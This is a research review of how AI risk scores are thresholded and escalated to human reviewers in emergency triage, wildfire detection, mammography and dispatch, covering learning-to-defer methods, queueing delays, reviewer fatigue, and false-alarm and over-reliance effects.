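*Native Probability Outputs for Clinical Triage* (You, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports calibration errors between 0.13 and 0.32 for five models. The models also rarely recognised when they needed more information. In 37 cases the right response was to ask the patient a question, and the best model did so in 10 of them. When one model was asked separately whether it had enough information, it flagged 36 of the 37 cases, but also 54 of the 98 that needed no question. The researchers set thresholds on one set of cases so that the model would flag at most 10% of those that needed no question, but on new cases it flagged 15% to 16% of them. A guaranteed threshold leaves a margin for this kind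 of increase.

### Chatbots and emergency triage

*Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) tested the chatbots on 112 written cases. They recommended care that was too slow in 23 of 415 emergency trials, or 5.5%. The chatbots rated their own confidence as "high" in 95.6% of ratings, including those for all 23 missed emergencies. A rule that sent answers rated below "high" to a clinician would therefore not have caught any of these emergencies. Of all the wrong answers, 97% recommended care that was too urgent.

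*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) found that ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health service, sent 52% of emergencies to a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of to an emergency department. In borderline cases where physicians considered either answer acceptable, it chose the less urgent one 73% of the time. If a missed emergency is worse than an unnecessary visit, it should choose the more urgent answer by default in these cases.

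The 52% comes from 64 responses to variants of four written cases, and one asthma scenario accounts for most of the failures. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested six other models on one version of each case. The models under-rated the urgency in 17% of responses when they had to follow the original answer format, and in 50% when they could answer patient-style messages freely. Yet all the free answers that counted as failures recommended same-day care, and 60% of the free answers made going to hospital depend on something the patient should check first. Such a conditional answer resembles a request for more information, but a single-message test counts it as a decision.

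Other test results are also concerning. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, three chatbots underestimated the risk in 8%, 16% and 22% of high-risk respiratory cases. *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* compared seven models with physicians' decisions on 39,375 real patients in Greece, and the best models chose the same urgency level as the physicians 61.7% of the time.

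A threshold can be useful even when the probabilities are poorly calibrated. In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) reused the cases from the ChatGPT Health study and asked models for a probability and a decision in separate queries. Most of the probabilities were poorly calibrated, but they ranked patients well. For the four main models, a randomly chosen emergency received a higher probability than a randomly chosen non-emergency 95% to 99% of the time. A hospital could therefore pick the threshold that would have produced the lowest total loss on a modest sample of its own cases, which is the remedy already described for uncalibrated forecasts.

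Yamin and colleagues also tried stating in the prompt how much worse one error is than the other. Telling a model that a missed emergency is ten times as bad as an unnecessary visit implies a threshold of 0.09, as in the fire example. With ratios of five or ten, GPT-5-mini, reportedly the model behind ChatGPT Health, sent about 50% more of the emergencies to hospital without making more unnecessary referrals. Claude models changed in the right direction but by less than the instruction implied, and some small models without reasoning hardly changed. A hospital that relies on such an instruction would have to check that its model follows it.

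The strong rankings come from the same four emergency cases and their variants. When Yamin and colleagues added textbook emergencies and counted borderline cases as emergencies too, the range fell from 95–99% to 88–94%. The models may therefore be worse at ranking borderline patients, for whom the position of the threshold matters most.

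## Who receives an escalated case

After a hospital or fire agency picks out its doubtful cases, it still has to decide who will review them. Reviewers are better at some cases than others, work at a limited speed and get tired, but the review band was based on the assumption that a reviewer is equally reliable on every case and always available.

### Learning to defer

A person may do no better than the system on the cases the system is least sure about, so escalating those cases may not help. Learning to defer is a family of methods in which the system keeps a case if it is more likely than the person to be right, and otherwise passes it on.

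Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, define the goal as the lowest error rate for the system and the person together. Let X be the information the system has about a case, Y the correct answer, h(X) the system's answer and D the person's answer. Let r(X) be 1 if the system defers and 0 if it does not. The quantity to minimise is

E[ 1{h(X) ≠ Y} × 1{r(X) = 0} + 1{D ≠ Y} × 1{r(X) = 1} ].

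Each 1{…} equals 1 if the condition in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise, and E is the average over all cases. The first term counts the system's mistakes on the cases it keeps, and the second counts the person's mistakes on the cases it defers. The total is lowest when the system defers exactly those cases where

P(D = Y | X) ≥ the highest P(Y = y | X) over all possible answers y.

The left side is the person's chance of being right, given what the system knows about the case. The right side is the system's chance of being right if it gives its best answer.

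In an invented example, four patches of possible smoke come in and a dispatcher has time for two.

| Patch | Chance the system is right | Chance the dispatcher is right | Sent if the system defers its least certain cases | Sent under learning to defer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thick haze | 0.55 | 0.50 | Yes | No |
| Dust near roadworks | 0.60 | 0.90 | Yes | Yes |
| Steam from a local plant | 0.80 | 0.98 | No | Yes |
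| Clear column of smoke | 0.95 | 0.93 | No | No |

The dispatcher has the same hazy view as the system and judges it slightly less accurately, but would recognise the plant's steam at once. Alone, the dispatcher would get 3.31 of the four cases right on average, and the system 2.90. Together they get 3.15 right if the system defers the two least certain cases, and 3.38 if it uses learning to defer. So a poor choice of cases can make the pair less accurate than the dispatcher alone.

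The two rules agree if the person is equally reliable on every case. Mozannar and Sontag's general version assigns penalties instead of counting errors, so that a missed fire can count for more than a false alarm. If the penalty for consulting the person is always the same, this version reduces to Chow's rule.

### Training the system around the person

The system has to learn where the person is reliable. Mozannar and Sontag treat "defer" as one more possible answer. During training, each example raises the score of the correct answer, and also the score of "defer" if the person got that example right. The system passes a case to the person when "defer" has the highest score.

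This requires past cases that record both the person's answer and the correct answer. CAL FIRE's records would not be enough, because its developers treat the staff's verdicts as correct. Learning how often staff are wrong would require comparing their verdicts with what crews found on the ground.

Training the predictor and the deferral rule together lets the system concentrate on the cases it will keep. Mozannar and Sontag tested this on small photographs of ten kinds of object, using real people's answers to simulate an average annotator. The annotator was right 95.2% of the time overall, but only 91.0% on cats. The jointly trained system deferred 48% of the images, and the system and annotator together were right on 96.3%. When separate models estimated the system's and the annotator's chances of being right, the system deferred only 21% of the images and the combined accuracy was 95.1%,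 about the same as the annotator alone.

A system trained this way may be poor at the cases it has learned to leave to the person. If that dispatcher is off sick during a fire, the agency may have to rely on the software for the cases it handles worst.

Adding a fairer reviewer can also make the results less fair. In a simulated test on abusive tweets, the classifier's false-positive rate was 0.226 higher for tweets in African-American English than for other tweets. The simulated reviewer's gap was 0.03. When separate models routed each tweet to either the classifier or the reviewer, the combined gap was 0.449, about twice the classifier's own. An agency should therefore check error rates by neighbourhood or patient group after routing, as well as for the software and the staff separately.

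### Choosing what the person sees

The best person for a case may depend on what extra information that person can get. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for choosing the person and the source of extra information together. Suppose a dispatcher is right 85% of the time and a local fire lookout 80%. With a second camera view, the dispatcher is right 87% of the time and the lookout 95%, but the system deducts five percentage points for obtaining the view. The lookout with the view then scores 90%, compared with 85% for the dispatcher without it. The lookout should therefore get the case and the view, even though the dispatcher is more accurate when neither has the view.

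The system can also send someone only part of a case. Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Humans Step In?*, divided the review of scientific papers into ten aspects, such as originality and clarity. They concluded that a human should judge the aspects where human judgement varies in ways the AI's scores do not explain, provided that this variation affects the decision. A large gap between human and AI scores does not by itself justify human review. If software always overstates a fire's size by half, for example, staff can correct the number without looking at the fire, but they have to look if it gives every fire nearly the same size.

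In tests on up to 3,408 conference submissions, human input on three aspects predicted the reviewers' scores almost as well as input on all ten. But Tan and colleagues used a language model to extract the human judgements from finished reviews, and they expect the method to perform worse in live use.

### When reviewers have too little time

If the dispatcher in the smoke example has time for only one patch, sending the haze, the least certain case, gives 2.85 correct answers on average, fewer than the system gets alone. Sending the dust gives 3.20, because the dispatcher's advantage over the system is largest there, at 0.30.

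Wu, Kher and Smyth (2026), in *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints*, prove the general rule for people or models that can each take a fixed share of the cases. Each case should go to whoever has the highest chance of being right after subtracting a shadow price for their time. The shadow price is just high enough to keep each one's share within the limit. In the example, any shadow price between 0.18 and 0.30 leaves the dispatcher with only the dust. The rule also applies when the person is better than the software at everything.

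A fixed share does not show how long cases wait. Suppose one reviewer clears 12 cases an hour, or one every five minutes on average, and cases arrive at random. For such a queue, Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, give the standard formula

average wait = ρ / (1 − ρ) × (1 + c²) / 2 × average review time.

Here ρ is the share of time the reviewer is busy, and c is the standard deviation of review times divided by their mean. The table assumes c is 1, so review times vary a good deal.

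| Cases per hour | Share of time busy | Average wait (minutes) | Average time from arrival to decision (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 50% | 5 | 10 |
| 9 | 75% | 15 | 20 |
| 10 | 83% | 25 | 30 |
| 11 | 92% | 55 | 60 |
| 12 or more | 100% | Grows without limit | Grows without limit |

At 10 cases an hour the reviewer still has spare time, but cannot use it on cases that have not yet arrived. Lowering the alert threshold so that referrals rise from 10 to 11 an hour adds 10% to the work but doubles the average delay. The average also does not show how long the slowest cases take. At 10 an hour, about 14% of cases take more than an hour, and at 11 an hour 37% do.

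*SARC* (2026), a framework for controlling AI agents, treats escalation as ineffective if the expected wait is longer than the time in which someone can still reverse the action. For a warning, the equivalent limit is the lead time. A half-hour wait may be acceptable for a river flood forecast three days ahead, but Nebraska's Morrill Fire travelled more than four miles on average in that time. If no operator can respond in time, the framework requires the system to treat the action as denied. That is sensible for an agent about to delete files, but denying a flood warning means that nobody is warned, which may be more harmful than issuing a mistaken warning.

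Sharing a queue between command centres reduces delay, but it sends some cases to reviewers who lack local knowledge. If two centres each have one reviewer and each receive 10 cases an hour, a joint queue cuts the average time to a decision from 30 minutes to about 16. However, half of the cases caused by steam from a local plant would then go to a reviewer who doesn't know about the plant.

Software that makes reviews faster on average can still lengthen the queue. Suppose every check takes exactly five minutes without AI help. With AI help, 95% take two minutes, but in the other 5% the reviewer misses an AI error, and the check and later corrections take 42 minutes in total. The average falls to four minutes. But at 10 cases an hour, the average wait rises from 12.5 to 23 minutes, because each long case delays those behind it. At 11.5 cases an hour, AI help cuts the wait from 57.5 to 38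 minutes, because reviewers without it would be working close to full capacity. Bartolucci and Vivo describe both effects and conclude that average task speed is a poor measure of whether AI helps.

### Escalating fewer cases as the queue grows

When a queue is long, each new case takes up the reviewer's five minutes and also delays the other cases. Bartolucci and Vivo show that reviewers who try to minimise total costs will then check fewer AI outputs and spend less time on each one, "precisely when it would matter the most".

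*Operating Imperfect AI* (Wang and Rachev, 2026) proposes a policy that escalates a case when the expected cost of letting the software decide is at least the review fee plus the shadow price of the delay. The shadow price rises with the backlog, so the system escalates fewer cases as the queue grows. If the software becomes less reliable, the expected cost of its decisions rises, but the system should escalate more cases only if the extra risk outweighs the extra congestion expected while the software is unreliable.

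Wang and Rachev simulated content moderation with 10 posts arriving each minute and five reviewers who could each check 1.2 posts a minute. A policy that tracked both the queue and the software's reliability had a 55% lower cost than a fixed threshold and reduced severe errors from 41% to 2.5%. The comparison overstates the policy's advantage, because the fixed threshold left an average of only 0.22 posts in the queue and the reviewers could have checked many more. A lower fixed threshold would probably have prevented many of the errors. Tracking the queue alone reduced the cost by nearly as much as tracking both, but adding reliability reduced severe errors from 4.7% to 2.5%.

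The policy relies on knowing how often the software is wrong, which is hard to learn if people check only the escalated cases. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) study a language model whose answers go either straight to the user or into an expert's queue. The system gets feedback only on deferred questions, and only after the expert has handled them. If the model happens to get a few early questions right, the system may overestimate its accuracy, stop deferring similar questions, and never get the feedback needed to correct the estimate. Saketos and colleagues avoid this by assuming that the model is less accurate than it looks until there is enough evidence. Their system therefore defers more at first, but still defers less when the queue is long.

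The tests measured confidence by how many of 20 generated answers agreed. On medical exam questions, one model was right only 79% of the time when all 20 agreed. Treating the agreement rate as the probability of being right led to 20 to 65 times as much avoidable loss as the best version of the learning method. The difference was much smaller on mathematics questions, where the agreement rate was more informative.

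### The same rule in a disaster

In a disaster, cases surge and each one matters more. Suppose a lightning storm raises referrals from 10 to 40 an hour for a reviewer who can handle 12. After three hours, 84 cases are waiting, which is seven hours of work. The reviewer cannot see most of them in time under any rule, so the proposal is right that staff must either choose which cases to skip or work through the queue in order and reach the urgent ones too late.

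It is less clear which cases reviewers should skip. In the earlier fire example, a missed fire cost 100, a false alarm 10 and a review 2, and the review band ran from 0.02 to 0.80. If congestion adds 4 to the cost of each review, the band narrows to 0.06–0.40. Patches above 0.40 should then get a crew without a review, and patches below 0.06 should get no response. If the disaster also makes both errors three times as costly, the band widens to 0.02–0.80 again, but the reviewer still clears only 12 cases an hour. The added congestion cost, which is the shadow price of the reviewer's time, then has to rise until no more than 12 cases an hour fall inside the band. So if the stakes rise equally for every error, the same cases should get the reviewer's time, but hiring another reviewer is worth three times as much.

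The stakes may also rise more for one kind of error than the other. If a missed fire becomes three times as bad and a false alarm stays as bad as before, the threshold for acting without a review falls from 0.09 to 0.03. A shortage of fire engines on a busy day would raise it again, because false alarms would do more harm.

In Wang and Rachev's model, the software decides every case that people do not see. But an advisory camera system cannot send an engine, so if staff skip a case, nothing happens. Escalating fewer cases in a surge therefore has the same effect as raising the alert threshold when a missed fire does the most harm. An agency can avoid this by deciding in advance what happens to cases that nobody has time to review. For example, it could send a crew to any patch above 0.40, although the system would then no longer be purely advisory for those cases.

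The software may also be least reliable in a disaster, when smoke covers half the images, which is a reason to escalate more cases. Wang and Rachev show that if more cases need a human check for safety than reviewers can clear, any threshold will leave the operator with either a queue that keeps growing or unsafe decisions. The operator then needs more reviewers or fewer cases. California's software already helps reduce the number of cases by merging sightings of the same fire.

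Escalating fewer cases as the queue grows is a reasonable way to manage a fixed team on a busy day, but it cannot replace extra staff in a disaster. The evidence for this approach comes from mathematical models and simulations, which mostly assume a steady average flow of independent cases. Those assumptions don't hold in a disaster, when one large fire can set off dozens of related alerts within minutes.

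### Reviewers whose accuracy changes

Wang and Rachev, like Saketos and colleagues, assume that reviewers are always right. But *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a workshop study of 197 radiologists in which specificity, the share of healthy cases correctly cleared, was 83% in the early morning and 72% in the late morning.

Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, include fatigue in the deferral rule. Their simulated reviewer improves during a warm-up period and then declines as the number of cases grows, so every case sent to the reviewer affects accuracy on later ones. It can therefore be better to let the software handle an easy case now so that the reviewer is fresher for a hard one later. In their tests, this approach was more accurate than rules that ignore fatigue when both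 deferred the same number of cases. But their reviewers do not recover during a session, so the simulations cannot show when a break would help.

Mou and colleagues' system learns how a person's accuracy usually changes over a session, rather than assuming a particular pattern of fatigue, and tracks whether the person's recent answers were right. On chest X-rays, it ranked a randomly chosen image with a given finding above one without it 84% of the time, compared with 79% for a system that ignored time. The researchers simulated the radiologist, and they exaggerated the changes in accuracy to make the methods easier to tell apart. A test that replayed three real people's answers to everyday photographs showed gains of 0.8 to 3.8 percentage points, although the smallest gain could be due to chance.

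Most of the benefit came from the usual pattern over time. When the researchers withheld all feedback on whether the annotators had been right, accuracy fell by at most 0.36 points. A control room might therefore get much of the gain from a simple schedule that sends fewer cases to people near the end of a shift. Feedback matters more when somebody has an unusually bad day. But a system that has almost stopped sending cases to a tired person gets too little feedback to detect when that person recovers, so Mou and colleagues suggest sending an occasional case to check. They also warn that employers could use such records to monitor workers.

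### Routing by score in breast screening

The best randomised evidence on routing by score comes from breast screening, where each scan traditionally needs two readers. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes German radiologists interpreting hundreds of images a week, most of which show no sign of cancer.

The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to standard reading by two radiologists. The software, Transpara, scores each examination's risk from 1 to 10 based on its most suspicious finding (*Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*) and marks suspicious areas on the image. One radiologist read examinations with low or intermediate scores, and two read those with high scores, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast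 cancer screening*.

The main outcome was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last screening. The first, second and fourth rows of the table come from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026), and the other two from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel.

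| Outcome | AI-supported screening | Two readers without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Cancers found at screening per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Reading workload | 44% lower | – |

A saving of 44% means that roughly nine in ten women had one reader instead of two. The trial tested whether this would raise the rate of interval cancers by more than 20%. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it, and the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.65 to 1.18, just below the limit of 1.20. A difference of this size could easily be due to chance, so the trial did not show that AI reduces interval cancers.

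The difference in sensitivity is less likely to be chance (p = 0.031), but it comes mainly from the extra cancers found at screening. Screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, while interval cancers fell by only 0.21. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives a confidence interval of −0.28 to 0.70 for that fall. Even if the fall were 0.70, at least half of the extra cancers would not have appeared before the next screening. Some would have been found then, when they might have been harder to treat, and others might never have caused harm. The expert panel considers the extra detections a benefit because most were small, invasive cancers that had not reached the lymph nodes. The next screening round should help settle this, because it should find fewer cancers in the AI group if the first round found them early.

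The trial cannot separate the effect of routing from that of the AI's marks, because the radiologists in the AI group also saw those marks. The marks may have helped a single reader find cancers that two unaided readers would have missed. They may also have made readers more likely to agree with the AI, even when it was wrong. Separating the effects would require one group with routing but no marks, and another with marks but two readers for every case.

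MASAI also did not use learning to defer, because the software added a second reader for scans more likely to show cancer, whether or not radiologists were better than the software at reading them. At least one radiologist read every scan, so the trial provides no direct evidence about letting software clear scans on its own.

### Other ways to route scans

*Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* simulated using AI scores to decide which scans radiologists read. It covered 13,896 past examinations, including those of 1,254 women with breast cancer. If the software had cleared every scan with a score of 1 to 5 and sent the rest to radiologists, they would have had 54% fewer examinations to read. They would have missed 15 (1.6%) of the 949 cancers they had found at screening and avoided 39% of the false positives.

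The unread scans would also have included 74 of the 305 interval cancers, or 24%. The radiologists had read these scans without finding the cancer, so leaving them unread would not have made the original result worse, but it would have removed any chance of a reader finding those cancers with better tools. The sample also contained far more cancer than ordinary screening does, so the 54% may not apply elsewhere. A simulation also cannot show whether radiologists would read differently if they knew the software had already removed the easy scans.

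ScreenTrustCAD, another study of AI in breast screening, kept two radiologists for every scan and used the AI as an independent third reader. The radiologists did not see the AI's results, so the AI could not influence their first readings. Any scan the AI scored above a set level went to a consensus meeting, even if neither radiologist had flagged it. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that this worked better than conventional reading. But this arrangement adds consensus meetings without removing any readings, whereas the MASAI routing cut the workload by almost half.

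Screening programmes can choose between these arrangements partly because they book patients in advance. If too many scans have high scores one week, a clinic can read some of them the next week. A dispatcher with 40 possible fires an hour cannot defer cases this way. The MASAI result therefore supports routing by score when cases arrive steadily, but does not show how well it would work in a surge.

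## How people respond to alerts

An alert prevents harm only if somebody acts on it, and people may ignore alerts because earlier ones were false. They may also accept a wrong alert, as the radiologists in the MASAI trial may have done when they saw the AI's marks. When the system sends no alert, they may take that as proof that they are safe. Each of these responses changes which threshold works best.

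### Ignoring alerts after false alarms

The "cry wolf" effect occurs when people become less willing to act on alerts after experiencing false alarms. In Carnation, a small town in Washington state, the mayor drove to the evacuation site each time the town's alarm sounded and found that "nobody's coming up", according to Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms*. One woman said she no longer trusted the alarm and would wait to find out whether it was real.

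LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, tested the effect in a laboratory. In each trial, participants saw an overnight temperature forecast and advice from a decision aid, then chose whether to salt a town's roads or risk ice. According to Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015), one group received 45 recommendations to salt, of which 29 (64%) were false alarms, and another received 56, of which 38 (68%) were false alarms. The second group was less likely to follow the advice and trusted the forecasts less. The effect was moderate, but the change that caused it was also moderate, at nine more false alarms and two more correct recommendations.

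Field studies have produced mixed evidence on how false alarms affect people's response to tornado warnings. For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Trainor, Nagele and colleagues interviewed 804 people within about a month of 17 tornadoes and false alarms. Where the share of a county's warnings that were false was ten percentage points higher, the odds of taking any protective action were about 18% lower, and the odds of sheltering rather than doing nothing were about 39% lower. However, only 11% of the households responded, and counties with many false alarms may differ from others in ways the analysis did not capture. People also had little idea how common false alarms were. Nearly two thirds rated their frequency at 1 or 2 on a 10-point scale, although more than half of warnings were false in most of the areas.

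Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed about 4,000 people in the southeastern United States and found no link between a county's share of false tornado alarms and whether people took protective action. On average, 87% to 88% of the warnings in participants' counties had been false, so the finding may not apply to places with fewer false alarms. Participants who believed that false alarms were common were slightly more likely to have acted, perhaps because people who take shelter are more likely to remember that no tornado came. When asked how they would react after a false alarm, 58% said they would be more likely to follow future warnings, and 38% said they would second-guess them.

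Other research is similarly mixed. Trainor and colleagues cite studies of hurricanes and floods that found no cry wolf effect. Lim and colleagues cite a study that found more deaths and injuries from tornadoes in areas with more false alarms, after allowing for tornado strength and warning length.

Bonafide, Lin and colleagues (2015) analysed 210 hours of video for *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time in a children's hospital*. About 87% of the patient alarms in intensive care and 99% of those on an ordinary ward needed no action. Nurses responded more slowly when they had heard more of these alarms in the previous two hours. A busy shift could cause both the alarms and the delays, but the nurses may also have been right to put other tasks first because so few alarms needed action.

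These studies support a real cry wolf effect in some settings, but not a single figure for its size.

### Alerts to emergency dispatchers

*Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) reports a randomised trial with emergency dispatchers in Copenhagen. The trial tested software that analyses emergency calls and estimates every second whether the caller is describing a cardiac arrest. When the estimate passed a threshold, the system randomly either showed the dispatcher an alert or suppressed it. Most of the alerts were false. Dispatchers were free to ignore an alert, but if they accepted it, they had to send an ambulance and a doctor's vehicle immediately.

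The software flagged 654 confirmed cardiac arrests that qualified for the analysis. Dispatchers recognised 93.1% of them with the alert and 90.5% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They were no faster with the alert, although the software detected the arrests about 20 seconds before they did.

Across all the calls it processed, the software detected 85.0% of arrests, compared with 77.5% for the dispatchers, but about 82% of its alerts were false. If the dispatchers had obeyed every alert, they would have recognised 54 more arrests and sent 1,519 more ambulances, or about 28 for each additional arrest recognised. Under the cost rule, obeying every alert is worthwhile if failing to recognise an arrest is more than 28 times as bad as sending an unnecessary ambulance, and many people would probably agree that it is.

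Blomberg and colleagues conclude that dispatchers did not comply with the alerts. The trial cannot show that false alarms were the reason, because everyone who saw alerts saw the same mixture of true and false ones. Dispatchers also already recognised nine in ten of the flagged arrests, so the largest possible gain was 9.5 percentage points, less than the 10-point gain the trial was designed to detect.

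A later Swedish trial had more success with a different kind of advice. *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch* (Spangler, Morelli and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,245 situations in which several low-priority patients were waiting for an ambulance. In about half of these, chosen at random, software marked the patient with the highest risk score. Dispatchers sent the first ambulance to that patient 80.9% of the time, compared with 54.0% when they could not see the scores.

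The advice therefore changed decisions, but its benefit is less certain. The first ambulance went to the sickest patient, judged by vital signs measured later, in 68.3% of situations with the advice and 62.5% without it. Choosing at random would have achieved 55.7%. The result has borderline statistical significance, and Spangler and colleagues warn that filling gaps in the data with different random values can change whether it is significant.

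The type of advice may explain why the Swedish dispatchers followed it more often. They had to choose one patient anyway, and the software helped them choose. In Copenhagen, following an alert meant sending an urgent response that the dispatcher might not otherwise have sent, and the alerts were usually wrong.

Spangler and colleagues found no significant decline in compliance over nearly four years, but their best estimate was that the odds of following the advice fell by 2% a month. At that rate the odds would halve in about three years, so the trial does not rule out a slow loss of trust.

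### Accepting a wrong alert

Over-reliance means accepting a system's advice when the person could have recognised that it was wrong. *Would you trust an emergency alert written by AI?* (Bittle, 2026) reports that a county emergency manager in Alabama published a chatbot's meteorologically inaccurate graphic of dangerous winds in October 2026. Controlled studies give a better idea of how often people accept such errors.

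*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with 38 doctors in a simulated ward, which had a mannequin, working monitors and a researcher playing the nurse. Each doctor treated six patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. For each patient, the doctor chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure, then saw advice that they believed came from an AI. The researchers had written the advice and made it unsafe in 76 of the 228 cases, with doses that were far too high or too low.

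Doctors said they would stop the system from automatically giving the recommended dose for 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The paper's summary gives 92% for the unsafe ones, but that includes doctors who asked for a senior opinion without stopping the dose. Doctors would therefore have let the dose go ahead for about one in six unsafe recommendations, and for about one in twelve they would not have asked for a senior opinion either.

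These rates are probably better than those in real practice, because the doses were extreme, nobody was in a hurry, and the doctors had committed to their own dose before seeing the advice. If one recommendation in 20 were unsafe, doctors who behaved this way would stop about 42 unsafe and 276 safe recommendations in every 1,000. Stopping safe advice does no harm if the doctor's own dose is just as good, but it removes much of the benefit of a system that is better than the doctor.

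Eye-tracking data from 19 of the doctors suggest that explanations did not help them catch errors. When the advice was unsafe, the doctors looked more often at the AI's screen, but not at its explanations, the patient's chart or the monitor. Junior doctors were much more likely than senior ones to ask for a second opinion (70% against 28%), so a system meant for juniors needs a senior doctor available to consult.

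The opposite error, rejecting correct advice, can be more common. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues (2025) asked 22 doctors to look for early cancer in videos of Barrett's oesophagus, a condition that can lead to cancer. Their counts cover 1,034 pairs of decisions, each with one decision made without AI and one made with it.

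| First decision | AI's advice | Decisions | Changed after seeing the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 240 | 86 (36%) became right |
| Right | Wrong | 70 | 20 (29%) became wrong |

Doctors were only slightly more likely to change their minds after good advice than after bad advice. They were right 69% of the time alone and 74% with the AI, while the AI was right 85% of the time. Most of the shortfall came from the 154 cases in which they stuck to a wrong answer despite correct advice. Doctors therefore needed to know when to be sceptical, because training them to be more sceptical in general would have made their results worse.

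People may also adjust too little to how accurate a system is. *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing* (Tajima, 2026) describes an experiment in which laypeople predicted the outcomes of speed dates with an AI's help. They agreed with the AI about 75% of the time when told it was 60% accurate, and 82% when told it was 95% accurate. Tajima also cites a study of 223 doctors and nurses assessing wounds, in which correct advice raised the odds of a correct decision tenfold and wrong advice made the clinicians less accurate.

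### The child-welfare score in Allegheny County

Since 2016, staff who screen reports of possible child abuse in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, have seen a risk score from 1 to 20, calculated from public records, when deciding whether to open an investigation. Unlike the doctors in these studies, they often have relevant information that is not part of the score, such as what the caller alleges.

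*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examined what happened when a technical fault caused the system to display wrong scores. The screeners changed their decisions after the county introduced the tool, so they were not ignoring it. But they were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though they did not know about the fault. This was also true when a high score called for a mandatory investigation, which screeners could avoid only with a supervisor's approval.

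Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, compared four years of child welfare screeners' decisions with those their scoring algorithm would have made alone. The gap between the shares of Black and white children referred for investigation would have been 20 percentage points under the algorithm alone, but was 9 points under the screeners' decisions. The smaller gap shows that the screeners used the score selectively, though it does not prove that they picked the right families.

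The Allegheny evidence is encouraging because it comes from real decisions, but it may not apply to a dispatcher who has only the hazy image that the software analyzed.

### Taking silence as proof of safety

A person who relies on silence stops looking for danger because the system has not sent an alert. This response is harder to study than the other two because there is no alert whose effect researchers can measure.

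The Copenhagen trial offers some indirect evidence on whether dispatchers take the absence of an alert to mean there is no arrest. Dispatchers in the control group were not shown an alert when the software detected an arrest, but they still recognised 90.5% of these arrests. Their overall recognition rate of 77.5% was also about the same as the roughly 77% reported before the trial. However, they had good reason not to rely on the absence of an alert, because the software was down for a quarter of all calls and they could not tell when it was running.

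The endoscopy study is less reassuring. Roser and colleagues report that doctors changed their minds to agree with the AI when it was wrong, both when it missed cancers and when it made false detections. This happened only 20 times in total.

False alarms can keep people from assuming that no alert means no hazard. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* cites a driving-simulator study in which people with an unreliable collision warning had learned to ignore it, so they were less affected when it missed a hazard. Conversely, if a fire camera almost never raised a false alarm, residents might stop phoning in smoke because they assumed the camera would catch it.

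An agency can check whether staff still notice events the system misses by giving them a small random sample of unflagged cases, without revealing the scores. The sample would also show how many events the system misses.

### How these responses change the threshold

The cost rule assumes that people act on every alert. If each false alarm makes them less likely to act on other alerts, it does more harm than the unnecessary response alone, and the best threshold is higher than the one the rule gives.

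Suppose the alerts in the invented month of 1,000 smoke patches now go straight to residents, and a missed fire is ten times as bad as an unnecessary response. The cost rule puts the threshold at 1/11, or about 0.09, so alerts should begin at a score of 0.1. Now suppose each false alarm lowers the share of alerts that residents act on by 0.1 percentage points. An ignored alert does no harm if it is false, but counts as a missed fire if it is correct.

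| Alert threshold | False alarms | Share of alerts acted on | Fires acted on | Total cost if residents act on every alert | Total cost with the cry wolf effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 10 | 99% | 40 | 610 | 614 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 98% | 49 | 520 | 530 |
| 0.3 | 90 | 91% | 73 | 290 | 354 |
| 0.1 | 207 | 79% | 74 | 277 | 427 |

The best threshold moves from 0.1 to 0.3. At 0.1 the system detects 13 more fires than at 0.3, but residents act on only one more, because they ignore a fifth of the alerts.

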